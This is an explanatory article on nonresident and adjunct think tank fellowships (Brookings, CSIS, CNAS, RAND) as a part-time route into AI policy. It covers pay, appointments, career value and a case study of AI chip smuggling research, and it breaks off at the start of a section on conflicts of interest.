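# Nonresident and Adjunct Think Tank Fellowships as a Part-Time Route into AI Policy

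## What nonresident and adjunct titles are, and how people get them

A nonresident fellow holds a title at a think tank while working mainly elsewhere, such as at a university, a company, a government body or another institute. A think tank is an organisation that does research and advocacy meant to inform or influence public policy. Its researchers write reports and op-eds, brief officials and legislators, and host roundtables and public events. Think tanks are useful largely because they can spend months on questions that busy officials have only an afternoon to consider.

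Many large American think tanks have part-time affiliates as well as salaried staff. These affiliate positions are the obvious place to look for someone who wants to work on AI policy without leaving a job elsewhere. The Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND all have such positions, or ones that sound similar, but their titles are not consistent from one institution to another.

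### The titles

A resident scholar's main job is a salaried post at the think tank. Brookings' job advertisement *Fellow/Senior Fellow, China Center* (2025) listed hiring ranges of $130,000 to $170,625 for a fellow and $186,000 to $225,000 for a senior fellow. CSIS set lower minimums of $80,000 and $115,000 for a post on a terrorism and irregular warfare project. The person hired would also oversee the project's budget, bring in new funding and supervise junior staff.

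Nonresident fellows are normally not employees of the think tank. Brookings leaves its nonresident scholars out of its workforce figures for this reason. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) also distinguishes "nonresident affiliates" from employees and resident affiliates, and gives them a separate disclosure form to complete each year. Nonresidents hold different ranks. Brookings' *Experts* page lists nonresident fellows, nonresident senior fellows (by far the largest group) and a few nonresident distinguished fellows, including the former Australian prime minister Julia Gillard.

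Visiting and placement fellows usually come for a fixed period and work at the think tank full time, often while another employer pays them. Brookings' "federal executive fellows" are an example. In January 2026, the *Experts* page for its Strobe Talbott Center, a foreign policy centre, included a US Air Force colonel and a colonel from Japan's Air Self-Defense Force.

"Visiting" is not a reliable sign of full-time work, though. GBH (2016), in an investigation published with The New York Times, described a visiting scholar at the American Enterprise Institute who was at the same time a senior vice president of a consulting firm. Nor does part-time always mean nonresident. Brookings' *Scholar in Residence, Center on Health Policy* advertised a two-year post at 60% FTE. (FTE stands for full-time equivalent, so 0.1 FTE is a tenth of a full-time job, or about half a day a week.)

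CSIS classes its adjunct fellows as non-resident, along with its senior advisers, senior associates, senior technical experts and holders of a few more senior titles. These categories are not very strict, since three people in the senior associates' section have the title of senior fellow, and one senior associate also directs a CSIS project on ocean security. An archived 2008 CSIS page, *Affiliated Advisers and Experts (Non-Resident)*, described non-residents as specialists who give CSIS researchers their views on studies in progress.

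CNAS uses "adjunct" where Brookings uses "nonresident". CNAS's *Technology & National Security* page lists adjunct associate fellows, adjunct fellows and adjunct senior fellows, several of them with their main job elsewhere. One is head of global affairs at Anthropic. Smaller organisations use the word similarly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Adjunct Advisors* page lists two adjunct advisers on AI policy and, more unusually, a "fractional" senior vice president.

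RAND, a nonprofit research institution, uses "adjunct" differently, for staff on a particular kind of contract. In 2025 it advertised a post under the job type "Adjunct Staff (Fixed Term)" for someone to test first-graders' reading in schools on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula. The job was temporary and part-time, at 10 to 20 hours in most working weeks, and paid $21 to $22 an hour without benefits. One advertisement can't show the full range of work RAND's adjuncts do, but this one shows that the title is not the same credential at RAND as at CNAS.

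The difference matters for people who are not American. RAND does not sponsor visas for adjunct staff, or for part-time employees who work fewer than 20 hours a week, so people cannot use an adjunct post there to move to the United States. Holders of titles that involve no employment need a visa less often, because they can stay where they live. One of CNAS's adjunct senior fellows is a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute.

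### How many people hold them

The numbers are larger than most outsiders would guess. The table gives counts from the institutions' own web pages.

| Unit | Date of list | Outside affiliates | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, whole institution | May 2026 | 331 | 197 senior associates, 78 senior advisers, 40 adjunct fellows, 16 others |
| CSIS, Wadhwani AI Center | May 2026 | 7 | 5 senior associates, 1 chief technology adviser, 1 adjunct fellow |
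| Brookings, whole institution | July 2026 | 240 | of 348 people on the list |
| Brookings, Center for Technology Innovation | July 2026 | 11 | of 16 people on the list |
| Brookings, Strobe Talbott Center | January 2026 | 12 | of 19 experts |
| CNAS, technology programme | December 2026 | 22 | of 33 people on the research team |

In its advertisement for the terrorism project, CSIS reported about 200 employees, more than 120 of them analysts. The advertisement is undated, so the ratio of non-residents to staff is rough, but non-residents clearly outnumber the entire paid staff. Brookings's non-residents compare with 108 resident fellows and senior fellows, out of 416 employees in July 2025.

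Brookings already had more nonresident than in-house scholars in 2014, when the Washington Post's *At fast-growing Brookings, donors may have an impact on research agenda* put the numbers at about 250 and 150. The nonresident figure has hardly changed in the twelve years since. It is harder to tell whether the in-house figure has really fallen, because the Post may have counted people whom Brookings now puts in other categories.

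Adding the lists together would count some people twice, since one person can hold titles at more than one think tank. Samuel Bendett, for instance, is both an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and a non-resident senior associate at CSIS.

Counting only the seven non-residents at the Wadhwani AI Center may also leave out other CSIS affiliates who work on AI. CSIS has more non-residents in its Strategic Technologies Program and in a programme on intelligence, national security and technology, where AI questions also come up.

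### Pay and hours

The most useful practitioner's account of these roles is Locke_USA's *Working at a DC policy think tank* (31 August 2021). The pseudonymous guide was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to choose careers and causes by how much good they can do. It draws on its writers' several years of policy work in Washington, background reading, and conversations with dozens of people, many with long think tank experience. It is informed testimony rather than a survey, and it is now five years old.

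According to the guide, nonresident and adjunct affiliations are typically unpaid or involve occasional contract work of up to 0.1 or 0.2 FTE (half a day or one day a week).

The institutions' disclosures are patchy but suggest the same. CSIS stated in 2008 that its non-resident experts were "not resident at CSIS nor are they compensated by the Center". In 2016, GBH also described the senior advisers and associates on the CSIS website as unpaid. Neither source shows what CSIS does in 2026 or rules out a fee for a particular project.

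Lipton and Williams (2016) reported in *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* that Kofi Bonner, an executive at the home builder Lennar, held an unpaid post as a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings.

So the sensible default is to expect no money, and to ask. RAND is the exception, because its adjuncts are staff and draw wages.

### How an appointment comes about

An appointment generally begins with a programme, not with the institution as a whole. The guide compares the biggest think tanks to conglomerates, with programmes that have their own cultures and a good deal of independence. CSIS, for example, had three separate teams working on China. Almost every non-resident title at CSIS is tied to a named programme, centre or chair, and whoever runs it is the person worth knowing.

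According to Locke_USA, virtually no think tank advertises nonresident roles. Leaders bring in people they already know, or people whom someone they trust has recommended, and they do it case by case. The guide's advice is accordingly to get to know staff and programme directors and find out whether one has something to offer them. (This would be poor advice for a RAND adjunct post. RAND takes applications only through its website and does not give informational interviews.)

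Some people are known to the programme because they used to work there. Janet Egan was deputy director of CNAS's technology programme when *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report on managing AI risks, came out in November 2025 (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), and was an adjunct senior fellow a year later. CNAS (2025) announced James Sanders as a new research associate that December, and by the following December Sanders was an adjunct associate fellow. Amy Liu, once interim president of Brookings, is now a nonresident senior fellow there. Three cases don't establish how common this is, but they show that people can take an outside title when they leave a think tank as well as when they first join one.

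An invitation follows if the director is interested. Sometimes the programme has a definite project and wants a particular person's expertise or contacts for it. Often the arrangement is looser, and according to the guide, many such titles exist because the fellow and the programme each benefit from the other's reputation.

The terms then normally go into a letter of appointment. Think tanks rarely publish these letters, so a prospective fellow has to ask about the exact title, the length of the term, any pay, how much work the programme expects, and who will handle drafts. The last item matters. Under Brookings' *Summary of Conflict of Interest Rules for Non-Resident Scholars* (2016), for example, each nonresident had a designated point of contact in a research programme, and anything the scholar wanted on the Brookings website had to go through that person.

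The think tank then makes the appointment public. Brookings' 2016 rules required scholars to keep a current biography or résumé on its website. CNAS sometimes also issues a press release, as it did on 6 October 2025 to announce that John Burke, a quantum specialist, was joining as an adjunct senior fellow. For most outsiders, the profile page is the only visible evidence of the appointment.

Eventually the title comes up for renewal or lapses. Brookings made continued affiliation depend on following its conflict-of-interest rules. It can also decline to renew a post, as it did with Bonner. These institutions have no apparent common term length, so anyone who plans to rely on the title for some years should find out early how long it lasts.

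### Who gets one

According to the guide, most nonresident roles go to mid-career people, mainly professors with relevant research, industry experts, and former policymakers or government staff. Some think tanks also give affiliations to a few more junior people. In a much more critical investigation of 75 think tanks, GBH reporters found a similar pattern, with many readily giving nonresident status to lobbyists, former officials and others who made their living from private clients.

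CNAS's technology team fits the description well. Its adjuncts include the Oxford lecturer, the Anthropic executive and a retired lieutenant general. Two are adjunct associate fellows, the most junior adjunct rank on the page, and one of those, Sanders, had been on the staff. So a recent graduate with no connection to a programme would probably do better to apply for a salaried junior post.

Think tanks generally don't advertise nonresident fellowships, but at least one has. Defense Priorities, which argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, advertised for a part-time, remote non-resident fellow. The duties include developing major research projects, writing reports and op-eds, organising and leading workshops with journalists and policymakers, tracking the administration's agenda, and promoting the work. Applicants need a master's degree or doctorate and five to ten years of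 experience in US foreign policy. They should also fit their interests to the organisation's agenda, which would make some academics uncomfortable.

The Defense Priorities advertisement shows that "non-resident" can describe an ordinary part-time job with a list of tasks and an open application, but it gave no salary or number of hours. One advertisement from outside AI policy does not overturn the guide's claim about how think tanks usually recruit, and the experience requested fits the same mid-career group.

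## How a part-time title gives outsiders a way into AI policy

A part-time title lets an outsider use a think tank's editors, press staff and contacts to turn specialist knowledge into something a policymaker might read, though a profile page alone doesn't get anyone a meeting with an official. Practitioners' accounts describe the usual steps in this process, most of which also appear in the published record of Tim Fist, a CNAS adjunct who works on AI chips and whose main job is at another think tank.

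### From a specialist's question to an official's desk

The work starts with a question that both the fellow and a programme director want answered. The fellow knows which questions have good technical answers, while the director has a better idea of what officials will soon have to decide and what a funder will support. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes a project, funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, that includes work on governing AI through computing hardware. A chip specialist would fit easily into that project, but someone with an equally good idea about AI in schools probably wouldn't, and is unlikely to get further than a first conversation.

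A question can also be badly timed. Miles Brundage (2024), then at OpenAI, wrote that many AI policy papers are little help to him for this reason. Some come so early that they are too abstract to act on, while others are specific enough but arrive after the decision. A director who follows the legislative calendar can help with timing even without knowing much about the technology.

Next, the fellow submits a draft and its evidence for internal review by readers at the institution who know the audience. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) thanked CNAS executive vice president Paul Scharre, Vivek Chilukuri, and others for feedback, and the publications and communications teams for editing and design.

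Review isn't always neutral. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics who has held part-time think tank affiliations, recalled in *The Ideas Industry* that at least once a think tank boss seemed to be working backwards from the conclusions he wanted. A draft can stall in review, though a nonresident with a salary elsewhere is better placed than a junior employee to take it to another publisher.

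The think tank then publishes the paper under its own name, though this is a weaker endorsement than it looks. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and the smuggling paper includes the usual statement that CNAS publications reflect only their authors' views. Busy readers can still see from the cover that an institution they recognise thought the work worth publishing.

Communications staff promote the paper with press releases, social media posts and events, and the fellow has to be available when reporters call. A title gives a reporter a quick reason to quote someone. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, for example, introduced a source on chip smuggling simply as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. But a title won't get the fellow a second call if the first answer was dull. Many papers have no effect beyond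 this publicity. According to the practitioners' guide to Washington think tanks, which is generally positive about the work, a lot of it has very little impact or none.

The last steps are mostly private and include briefings, roundtables, memos and conversations over coffee. If these go well, officials eventually ask the fellow for advice unprompted. Fellows rely on the institution for invitations but have to answer the questions themselves. According to World Politics Review's *Think Tank Tradecraft*, officials and the outside specialists who follow their work regularly discuss policy problems, in person and in writing.

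Officials can also use these meetings to persuade the experts. Brookings' *Who Influences Whom* includes a satirical sketch of such a meeting, in which a senior official summons think tank experts for a private talk and keeps them waiting while he reads email. An invitation is therefore poor evidence that a fellow has changed anyone's mind.

### Tim Fist and the smuggling of AI chips

Fist worked as an engineer on AI chips and software for about five years before moving into policy. A speaker biography for a 2023 chip industry conference, SEMI's *Tim F*, lists him as a fellow at CNAS. He later moved to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to IFP's *Tim Fist*, he is now its director of emerging technology policy and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. So CNAS already knew his work when he became an outside affiliate.

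The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. On 11 December 2024, Fist, Tao Burga and Chilukuri published CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), and CNAS (2024) put out a press release. They argued for "hardware-enabled mechanisms", functions built into chips to make the rules easier to enforce.

Five months later, on 15 May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US House. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for chip security mechanisms, a subject close to that of the CNAS paper. The paper may have helped inspire the bill, but the timing is equally consistent with legislators getting the idea from someone else, and several groups were working on the same problem.

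The second paper came out on 11 June 2025, and CNAS again put out a press release the same day. Fist's co-author, Erich Grunewald, was a former software engineer working as a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so neither author worked mainly at CNAS. They collected news reports of smuggling and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from the known cases. Their median estimate was that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but they thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

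One of Grunewald and Fist's six recommendations was that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. The Commerce Department could then require periodic proof as a condition of export licences. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, so this paper can't have prompted it, but the paper did give the bill's supporters a number to cite.

The number began to travel before the paper was out. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cited a forthcoming CNAS report for an estimate of 100,000 chips, and warned readers that the figure was very imprecise. At least one later user was less careful. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill with the statement that an estimated 140,000 chips had gone to China in 2024, and gave no range beside the figure. (The authors were not entirely consistent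 themselves. In one passage they wrote that the evidence strongly suggested at least 100,000 chips, which is hard to square with a range that starts at 10,000.)

The paper's number, then, reached the bill's advocates. The trail into government is much fainter:

- The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0, as Bill Huizenga's office announced in *UNANIMOUS*. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Huizenga credited technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry.
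- The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for legislators, lists the bill. The 65 footnotes to its main text cite work from CSIS and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but neither of Fist's CNAS papers.
- In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on China asked Congress to pass the bill. Its footnotes cite a study of chip exports by Georgia Adamson and colleagues at IFP, and again neither CNAS paper.

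The one documented link from this record to a government report leads to Fist's main employer, so these documents don't prove that Fist's adjunct work changed policy. The CNAS papers may still have had an effect. Brundage warns people who move into policy from universities not to expect academic standards of credit, and a private briefing to a congressional aide would not appear in a footnote.

It is also hard to say how much the title added. Fist would have known about chips without it, and IFP could have published and publicised the same research. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Tim Fist*, gives him a third affiliation and reports citations in Wired, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, among others. CNAS contributed reviewers, editors, press releases and a place at its events. Its conference site has a page, also titled *Tim Fist*, that lists him under both of his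 think tank titles. CNAS probably also gave the work a better hearing among people who see chips as a national security matter. AI Frontiers attributed the early estimate to CNAS, which suggests that the CNAS name had some value to the writer. This benefit is plausible but fairly modest, since Fist already had a platform in Washington.

### Academics and AI company staff

A university academic usually needs a think tank's audience more than its credibility. Daniel Drezner is a well-documented example, although his field is foreign policy, not AI. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Daniel W. Drezner* lists him as a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School with nonresident titles at both the Chicago Council and Brookings. He also had a column at The Washington Post and had worked at the Treasury and at RAND. Someone with that record could reach policymakers without a nonresident title,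 and it would be very difficult to tell what either of his added.

Researchers at independent institutes are in a similar position. According to his Lawfare biography, Markus Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford, and an adjunct fellow at CNAS, and had previously worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office. The CNAS title offers an obvious connection to Washington for someone who works in Britain, though the biography doesn't show that any American official used his research because of it.

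People who work for AI developers have a different problem. Brundage wrote that it is hard for someone in industry to be seen as neutral ("maybe informed, but not neutral"). Company staff also find it harder to publish their own ideas, because readers may take a paper as the company's official position. Academics and people at non-profits are more easily seen as impartial, but they know less about the newest systems.

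A think tank title seems to suit this situation. It lets a company employee contribute inside knowledge in a setting that looks less corporate, and perhaps discuss questions that the company has no reason to publish on. Some developers' staff hold such titles, including the Anthropic executive who is an adjunct at CNAS. Brundage says he has been an affiliate of "various think tanks", but he doesn't name them or connect them to any government decision. His essay gives one insider's explanation of why the arrangement might appeal to both sides.

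A fellowship title can't make someone neutral. An official who learns that a paper on AI regulation was written by an AI company employee will probably discount it somewhat, whatever affiliation is on the cover. An official who doesn't learn this is worse off, because they can't take the possible bias into account.

### What distance costs

Drezner thinks part-time affiliates miss the traditional advantage of think tank staff, which he described in *The Ideas Industry* as the "informal scuttlebutt they glean from being based in Washington, DC". He couldn't recall ever knowing more about the policy details of an issue than his think tank colleagues did.

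Much of the "scuttlebutt" is practical. A person who wants an agency to adopt a rule needs to know whether the agency has the legal authority, who will object, when the budget closes, and which similar proposal failed a few years ago and why. People learn this by talking regularly to those involved. In the Brookings sketch, for example, the expert has already been hinting to colleagues about the meeting the day before it happens, and somebody in another city would have missed those hints.

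Drezner's argument is one academic's testimony about foreign policy, and it predates the spread of video meetings. But he had worked in government and held think tank affiliations, so he was well placed to compare. Brundage's account of AI policy partly supports him. Brundage wrote that companies know the most about the technology, while governments know the most about which policies are feasible and likely. An academic far from both would therefore be short of both kinds of information.

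Some valuable evidence, though, can be gathered without any connection to Washington. Anyone who reads Chinese can search Chinese marketplaces for smuggled chips from anywhere. The government was also poorly equipped to do this work. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the chip controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. An outsider with technical knowledge and a few free months could contribute a good deal.

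Officials also often lack time to learn. A former State Department official quoted in the practitioners' guide said that colleagues relied on the knowledge they had brought with them. If that is typical, someone who has studied a subject for years can help officials even without knowing the latest news from Congress.

The smuggling paper required both technical and policy knowledge. Estimating the number of chips took technical understanding and patience. The recommendations depended on knowing that the bureau could create a new notification requirement under its existing authority, and that the White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million. Policy details like these are much easier to get right with a colleague in Washington to check them. Fist's case doesn't show whether someone can manage without such a colleague, because he was an outsider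 only to CNAS and his main job was at another Washington think tank.

A fellow who lives elsewhere would do well to write with a resident colleague, or at least to ask one early on whether the question is still open and who could act on the answer. A nonresident who sends in a finished paper and waits for the institution to find readers misses out on this help, which is the part of the fellowship that distance makes most valuable.

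Nonresident fellows can also convene people from a distance. *Five things I now think I think about think tanks* (Drezner, 2015) describes a conference at the Fletcher School, in Massachusetts, that brought together academics, think tank staff and journalists. But not many nonresident fellows have a university to host their events.

### How policymakers judge the source

All of this assumes that a think tank's name makes officials take a paper more seriously. No study appears to isolate the effect of a nonresident title. A good study would show officials the same paper with different descriptions of its author, such as "professor", "AI company employee" and "AI company employee and nonresident fellow", and ask how much they trusted it.

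Research on think tanks often addresses other questions. *What Do Think Tanks Think?*, for instance, examines the foreign policy preferences of think tank staff and whether they differ from those of academics. It argues that the common view of think tanks as a source of hardline policies rests on a few salient cases rather than systematic testing. Claims about nonresident fellows have the same weakness. Brundage's view that readers trust academics and non-profits more than companies is reasonable and comes from experience, but it is an impression, and he doesn't say whether a second affiliation changes that trust.

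Citations provide a little more evidence. Congressional Research Service footnotes cite CSIS and Georgetown research alongside company filings, federal rules and newspaper reports, so think tank work does reach the analysts who brief Congress. The footnotes give each author's name and institution but not whether the author was on staff, so a legislator reading them couldn't tell a resident scholar from someone with a full-time job elsewhere.

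## What the title is worth to a career, and how much work stands behind it

A nonresident title is worth having partly because readers often can't tell an outside affiliate from a resident scholar. The practitioners' guide to Washington think tanks describes many of these appointments as a trade in reputation. The fellow gets a line on the CV, a byline to publish under and another place to meet people, while the programme looks bigger. According to the guide, a programme with the equivalent of about two full-time paid staff can easily list more than ten people on its website.

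People who know the field offered that ratio as an illustration, not a count. It is plausible, though, since a 2026 list of experts on the CNAS website had 97 adjuncts and 30 residents. CNAS puts them under separate headings, so an attentive reader can see the difference. Both sides give up very little in the trade, which is also why an outsider can't infer much from the title alone.

### The parts of career capital

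Career capital means the skills, contacts, reputation and credentials that help a person get and do later work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on high-impact careers, judges jobs in its guide *The US AI policy landscape* by whom you would meet, what you would learn, which skills you would build and how strong a credential you would get. For nonresidents, published work is also worth considering, as is the chance to find out whether they like policy work and are good at it.

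The appointment itself brings only a credential. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a credential by the institution's reputation, how competitive the selection was, and what work the person produced. Brookings and CNAS have the reputation, but they rarely hold open competitions for nonresident and adjunct titles, and the output is up to the fellow. People inside think tanks know this, and the practitioners' guide says job applicants can probably ignore a programme's nonresidents when they research their future colleagues. The title is therefore likely to impress a conference organiser more than a hiring manager in Washington.

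The title brings some contacts, since it gives the fellow a reason to write to people and leads to some invitations. Most of these contacts will be weak ties, who can answer a specific question but won't do much more. The guide puts more value on mentors and "sponsors", senior colleagues who recommend someone for jobs and sometimes bring them along into government, and few people will do that for a fellow they hardly know.

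Published work takes effort, but it is where a part-timer can compete with the staff. According to the guide, a few good policy papers can be enough to make someone a recognised expert, particularly if they contain something new. A nonresident with an original finding and a free month could write one such paper.

Policy skills are harder to pick up part-time. People learn to write a one-page memo, or to judge when in the budget cycle to raise an idea, by doing it repeatedly while someone corrects them. A fellow who writes one paper a year gets that feedback only about once a year.

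The fellowship is also a poor test of whether someone would like a staff job at a think tank. It shows whether they enjoy writing for officials, but it leaves out most of the fundraising, event planning and administration that fill an employee's week.

### What 208 hours can buy

A full-time year of 52 forty-hour weeks is 2,080 hours, so 0.1 FTE is 208 hours. That is four hours a week, or a little over five full working weeks. The table shows one way to spend those hours, based on illustrative guesses, not data on what fellows do.

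| Activity | Hours in the year |
|---|---|
| One substantial paper, including interviews, review and revision | 140 |
| Four briefings, at eight hours each with preparation | 32 |
| One op-ed | 12 |
| A monthly call with the programme | 12 |
| Reporters' questions, email and administration | 12 |
| Total | 208 |

The 140 hours for the paper are realistic only for someone who already knows the subject. A person who has to learn it first would spend the year reading.

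An unpaid fellow who does a tenth of a year's work gives the think tank labor worth about $13,000 to $17,000, at the salaries Brookings advertised for a resident fellow in 2025.

A full-time junior researcher has far more time but controls less of it. If leave and holidays take five weeks, 1,880 working hours remain. If research takes two-fifths of those, it gets 752 hours, more than five times what the nonresident spends on the paper. The other 1,128 hours go to work such as scheduling, budgets and events, all of which appear in a Council on Foreign Relations advertisement for a research associate that the guide quotes. Some of this is drudgery, but it is also how a newcomer picks up the practical knowledge that distant fellows miss. The junior researcher might finish the year with two or three co-written papers, or with none under their own name if the senior scholars have their assistants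 ghostwrite.

Many titles require much less than 208 hours. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Non-Resident Fellows* (2025) sets out unusually clear terms for an unpaid, two-year fellowship at a digital rights group in Washington. The fellowship is open only to academics with a doctorate, a law degree or the equivalent. In two years, a fellow must do at least one of three things: co-write a blog post or take part in a podcast, contribute to an event, or help with a funding proposal. A fellow could do this in a few days. The organisation encourages fellows to do more, but doing so doesn't change their title.

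### Three careers

A think tank might cite Gregory Allen as proof that adjunct posts can help a career. CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen* lists him as a former adjunct senior fellow. According to a biography on GovExec, a news outlet for federal employees, he wrote or co-wrote seven reports on AI and national security at CNAS before he joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. At the pace in the table, seven reports would take seven years, so he probably worked more than half a day a week or shared much of the writing.

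Allen spent three years at the Pentagon centre, where he became director of strategy and policy. CSIS then hired him to direct its AI Governance Project (CSIS, 2022) and later made him director of its new Wadhwani Center, which began with a $5 million commitment from a CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023). He later became a senior adviser there and testified to the Senate in that role. By September 2026 he was running his own firm, Decision Tree Research, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

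The record doesn't establish that Allen's part-time title led to his Pentagon job. He also had two Harvard degrees, experience at the White House science office and the space company Blue Origin, and a study of AI and national security done for an intelligence research agency. The seven reports may well have helped him into government, but once he had been there, the title itself was apparently no longer worth mentioning. The 2022 CSIS announcement cites his Pentagon and Blue Origin jobs and leaves out CNAS, as does the SEMICON Taiwan biography.

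Kevin Wei's career ran in a different order. Wei was a fellow at RAND from 2023 to 2025 and then became an adjunct technical analyst in its Technology and Security Policy Center. Wei has a Harvard law degree and a master's in computer science, and had already worked in the tech industry. The publications on Wei's RAND profile include a 2025 paper on comparing AI models with human baselines and a 2026 paper, with Lennart Heim, on reporting systems for harms from AI. The adjunct post came after the fellowship, so it looks more like a way to keep working with a known colleague than a way in. (It is also a staff post, unlike an adjunct title at CNAS.)

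Samuel Bendett has kept the same main employer while holding his titles at CNAS and CSIS. He is an adviser at CNA, a research organisation, where he studies Russian drones, autonomous weapons and military AI. All three affiliations were still current in August 2026, according to CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026). Each institution benefits from work he would probably do anyway. The introduction to Jacobsen's interview with him, *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, names all three, and CSIS includes the interview in its press coverage of him. Reporters presumably call Bendett because few other people follow Russian military robots so closely, and a third affiliation seems to add little to that beyond more invitations.

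These careers don't show what each person would have done without the title. Programme directors choose people who already have expertise, contacts or a senior post, and those things would have helped their careers anyway. CNAS (2026), for example, announced two new adjuncts in its Indo-Pacific programme who came from senior positions in the White House, the Pentagon and the CIA. Adjuncts who come from a think tank's own staff, such as Tim Fist, had also been selected once already, when the think tank hired them.

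If fellows go on to better jobs than people without the title, most of the gap could come from who gets chosen rather than from the title itself. A fairer comparison would be between fellows and people whom directors seriously considered but didn't appoint. Think tanks don't publish those names, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

### Thin engagement

According to the practitioners' guide, many nonresidents don't really know what is going on in their programmes, and this is more likely the more senior the fellow is. This fits the incentives, since a think tank benefits from just listing a former cabinet official on its website, and the official has many other demands on their time.

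An outsider can check for some signs of a fellow's work: dated publications under the think tank's name, a named project, events at which the fellow spoke, and a biography that matches the fellow's present job. Dates matter most, because the reports on an undated list could all come from one year a decade ago.

Bendett passes easily. CSIS's *Samuel Bendett* lists events in June 2024 and May 2025, a podcast in April 2025, and 23 press items. The events are better evidence than the press items, since a newspaper may have quoted him for his CNA work. The host of the 2025 event, "Mr. Allen" in the transcript, introduced Bendett as a non-resident scholar at CSIS, so he was there partly in that role.

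CNAS's *Brendan McCord*, a profile still online in March 2026, is almost certainly a leftover page rather than evidence of a current title. It says he is an adjunct senior fellow and head of machine learning at "Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx)", a Pentagon technology office. He left that job long ago, and Mercatus Center's *Brendan McCord* describes him as the founder and chair of the Cosmos Institute, which works on AI and philosophy. He is also missing from CNAS's 2026 list of adjuncts, although the list includes people appointed that February.

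His biography was probably out of date even while he held the title. An undated author note at Brookings puts his Pentagon jobs in the past but his CNAS post in the present. This reflects on CNAS's website more than on McCord, who may not have known the page was still there. CNAS did change Allen's label to "former", so it updates some profiles but not others. Anyone checking a credential should therefore look at the current list of adjuncts as well as the individual's page.

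However, useful advice often leaves no public trace. The Center for Democracy & Technology invites its fellows to policy strategy calls and may ask them to comment on draft positions and white papers. Helping with a funding proposal also counts towards the fellowship's requirement, though nobody outside would see it. A retired official who spends twenty minutes explaining that an agency has no power to do what a draft recommends may save the programme more trouble than another blog post would.

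A stranger has no reason to give the title much weight when a fellow's record is empty, even though the fellow may have done some work. Someone offered a fellowship can get better evidence by asking the programme director what the last few adjuncts did.

### Who should seek a title

80,000 Hours advises people to prepare for "policy windows", short periods when a crisis or discovery makes new policy possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, too soon for anyone to have become an expert on surveillance law in the meantime. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, biosecurity specialists quickly became sought-after advisers. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, the short version of the advice published in February 2026, recommends building expertise and connections in advance, staying flexible, and avoiding long prerequisites such as PhDs if the key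 decisions may come within a few years.

This makes a nonresident title most attractive to a specialist who wants to keep their main job. A chip engineer or a professor of computer security can be useful without two years of training when Congress takes up their subject, but they need an editor and a few people in Washington who will answer their emails. It helps to have both before Congress starts. The title is worth seeking if they have a definite question, a director who wants the answer, and half a day a week that they will actually spend on it. It also suits people leaving a think tank who want to finish or continue a line of research.

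Someone near the start of a policy career should usually look for a full-time post. At 0.1 FTE, it takes ten years to gain one year of full-time experience, which is far too slow for anyone who expects the most important AI decisions within three to five years. Junior think tank researchers typically leave after two or three years, so someone who starts now would be ready to move while those decisions were still being made. Congress is another option. 80,000 Hours thinks three years as a congressional staffer often signals more practical policy knowledge than three years at a think tank, and many staffer jobs require only a bachelor's degree. It also suggests fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress for people who want to get close to policymaking quickly. These full-time posts may require a move to Washington and a pay cut, but they teach things that people can't learn just from holding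 a title.

Some people don't need a fellowship. The title adds little for a former official whom congressional staff already call, or for a researcher whose own institute publishes policy papers and has a press team. A technical expert with one good finding may need only a co-author at a think tank, or a single article. Brookings lists McCord as a "guest author", so it is possible to get a byline there without a fellowship.

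## Conflicts of interest and the rules meant to contain them

A conflict of interest is an outside interest that improperly influences a person's work for an institution, or appears to. Nonresident fellows face such conflicts more often than resident scholars because nearly all of them earn their living elsewhere. Having two roles is not misconduct, and an AI company's engineer who criticizes the drafting of a bill may be both sincere and correct.

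Problems arise when an audience credits a view to an independent institution while an interested party is paying the author. This can happen without anyone lying. A consultant writes a study for a client and lists a think tank fellowship among several titles, a reporter shortens the list, and readers conclude that the think tank did the research. Pippenger's *Senator Warren Puts D.C. Think Tanks on Notice* distinguishes this from the more familiar worry about companies funding think tanks. Here the think tank's reputation suffers even if it took no money from the client and had no part in the study.

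### Robert Litan and Brookings

In 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule to make retirement advisers act in their clients' best interest. The Capital Group, a large mutual fund manager that opposed the rule, commissioned a study of it from the consulting firm Economists Incorporated. Robert Litan and Hal Singer wrote the study, which criticized the rule. Litan was also an unpaid nonresident senior fellow at Brookings.

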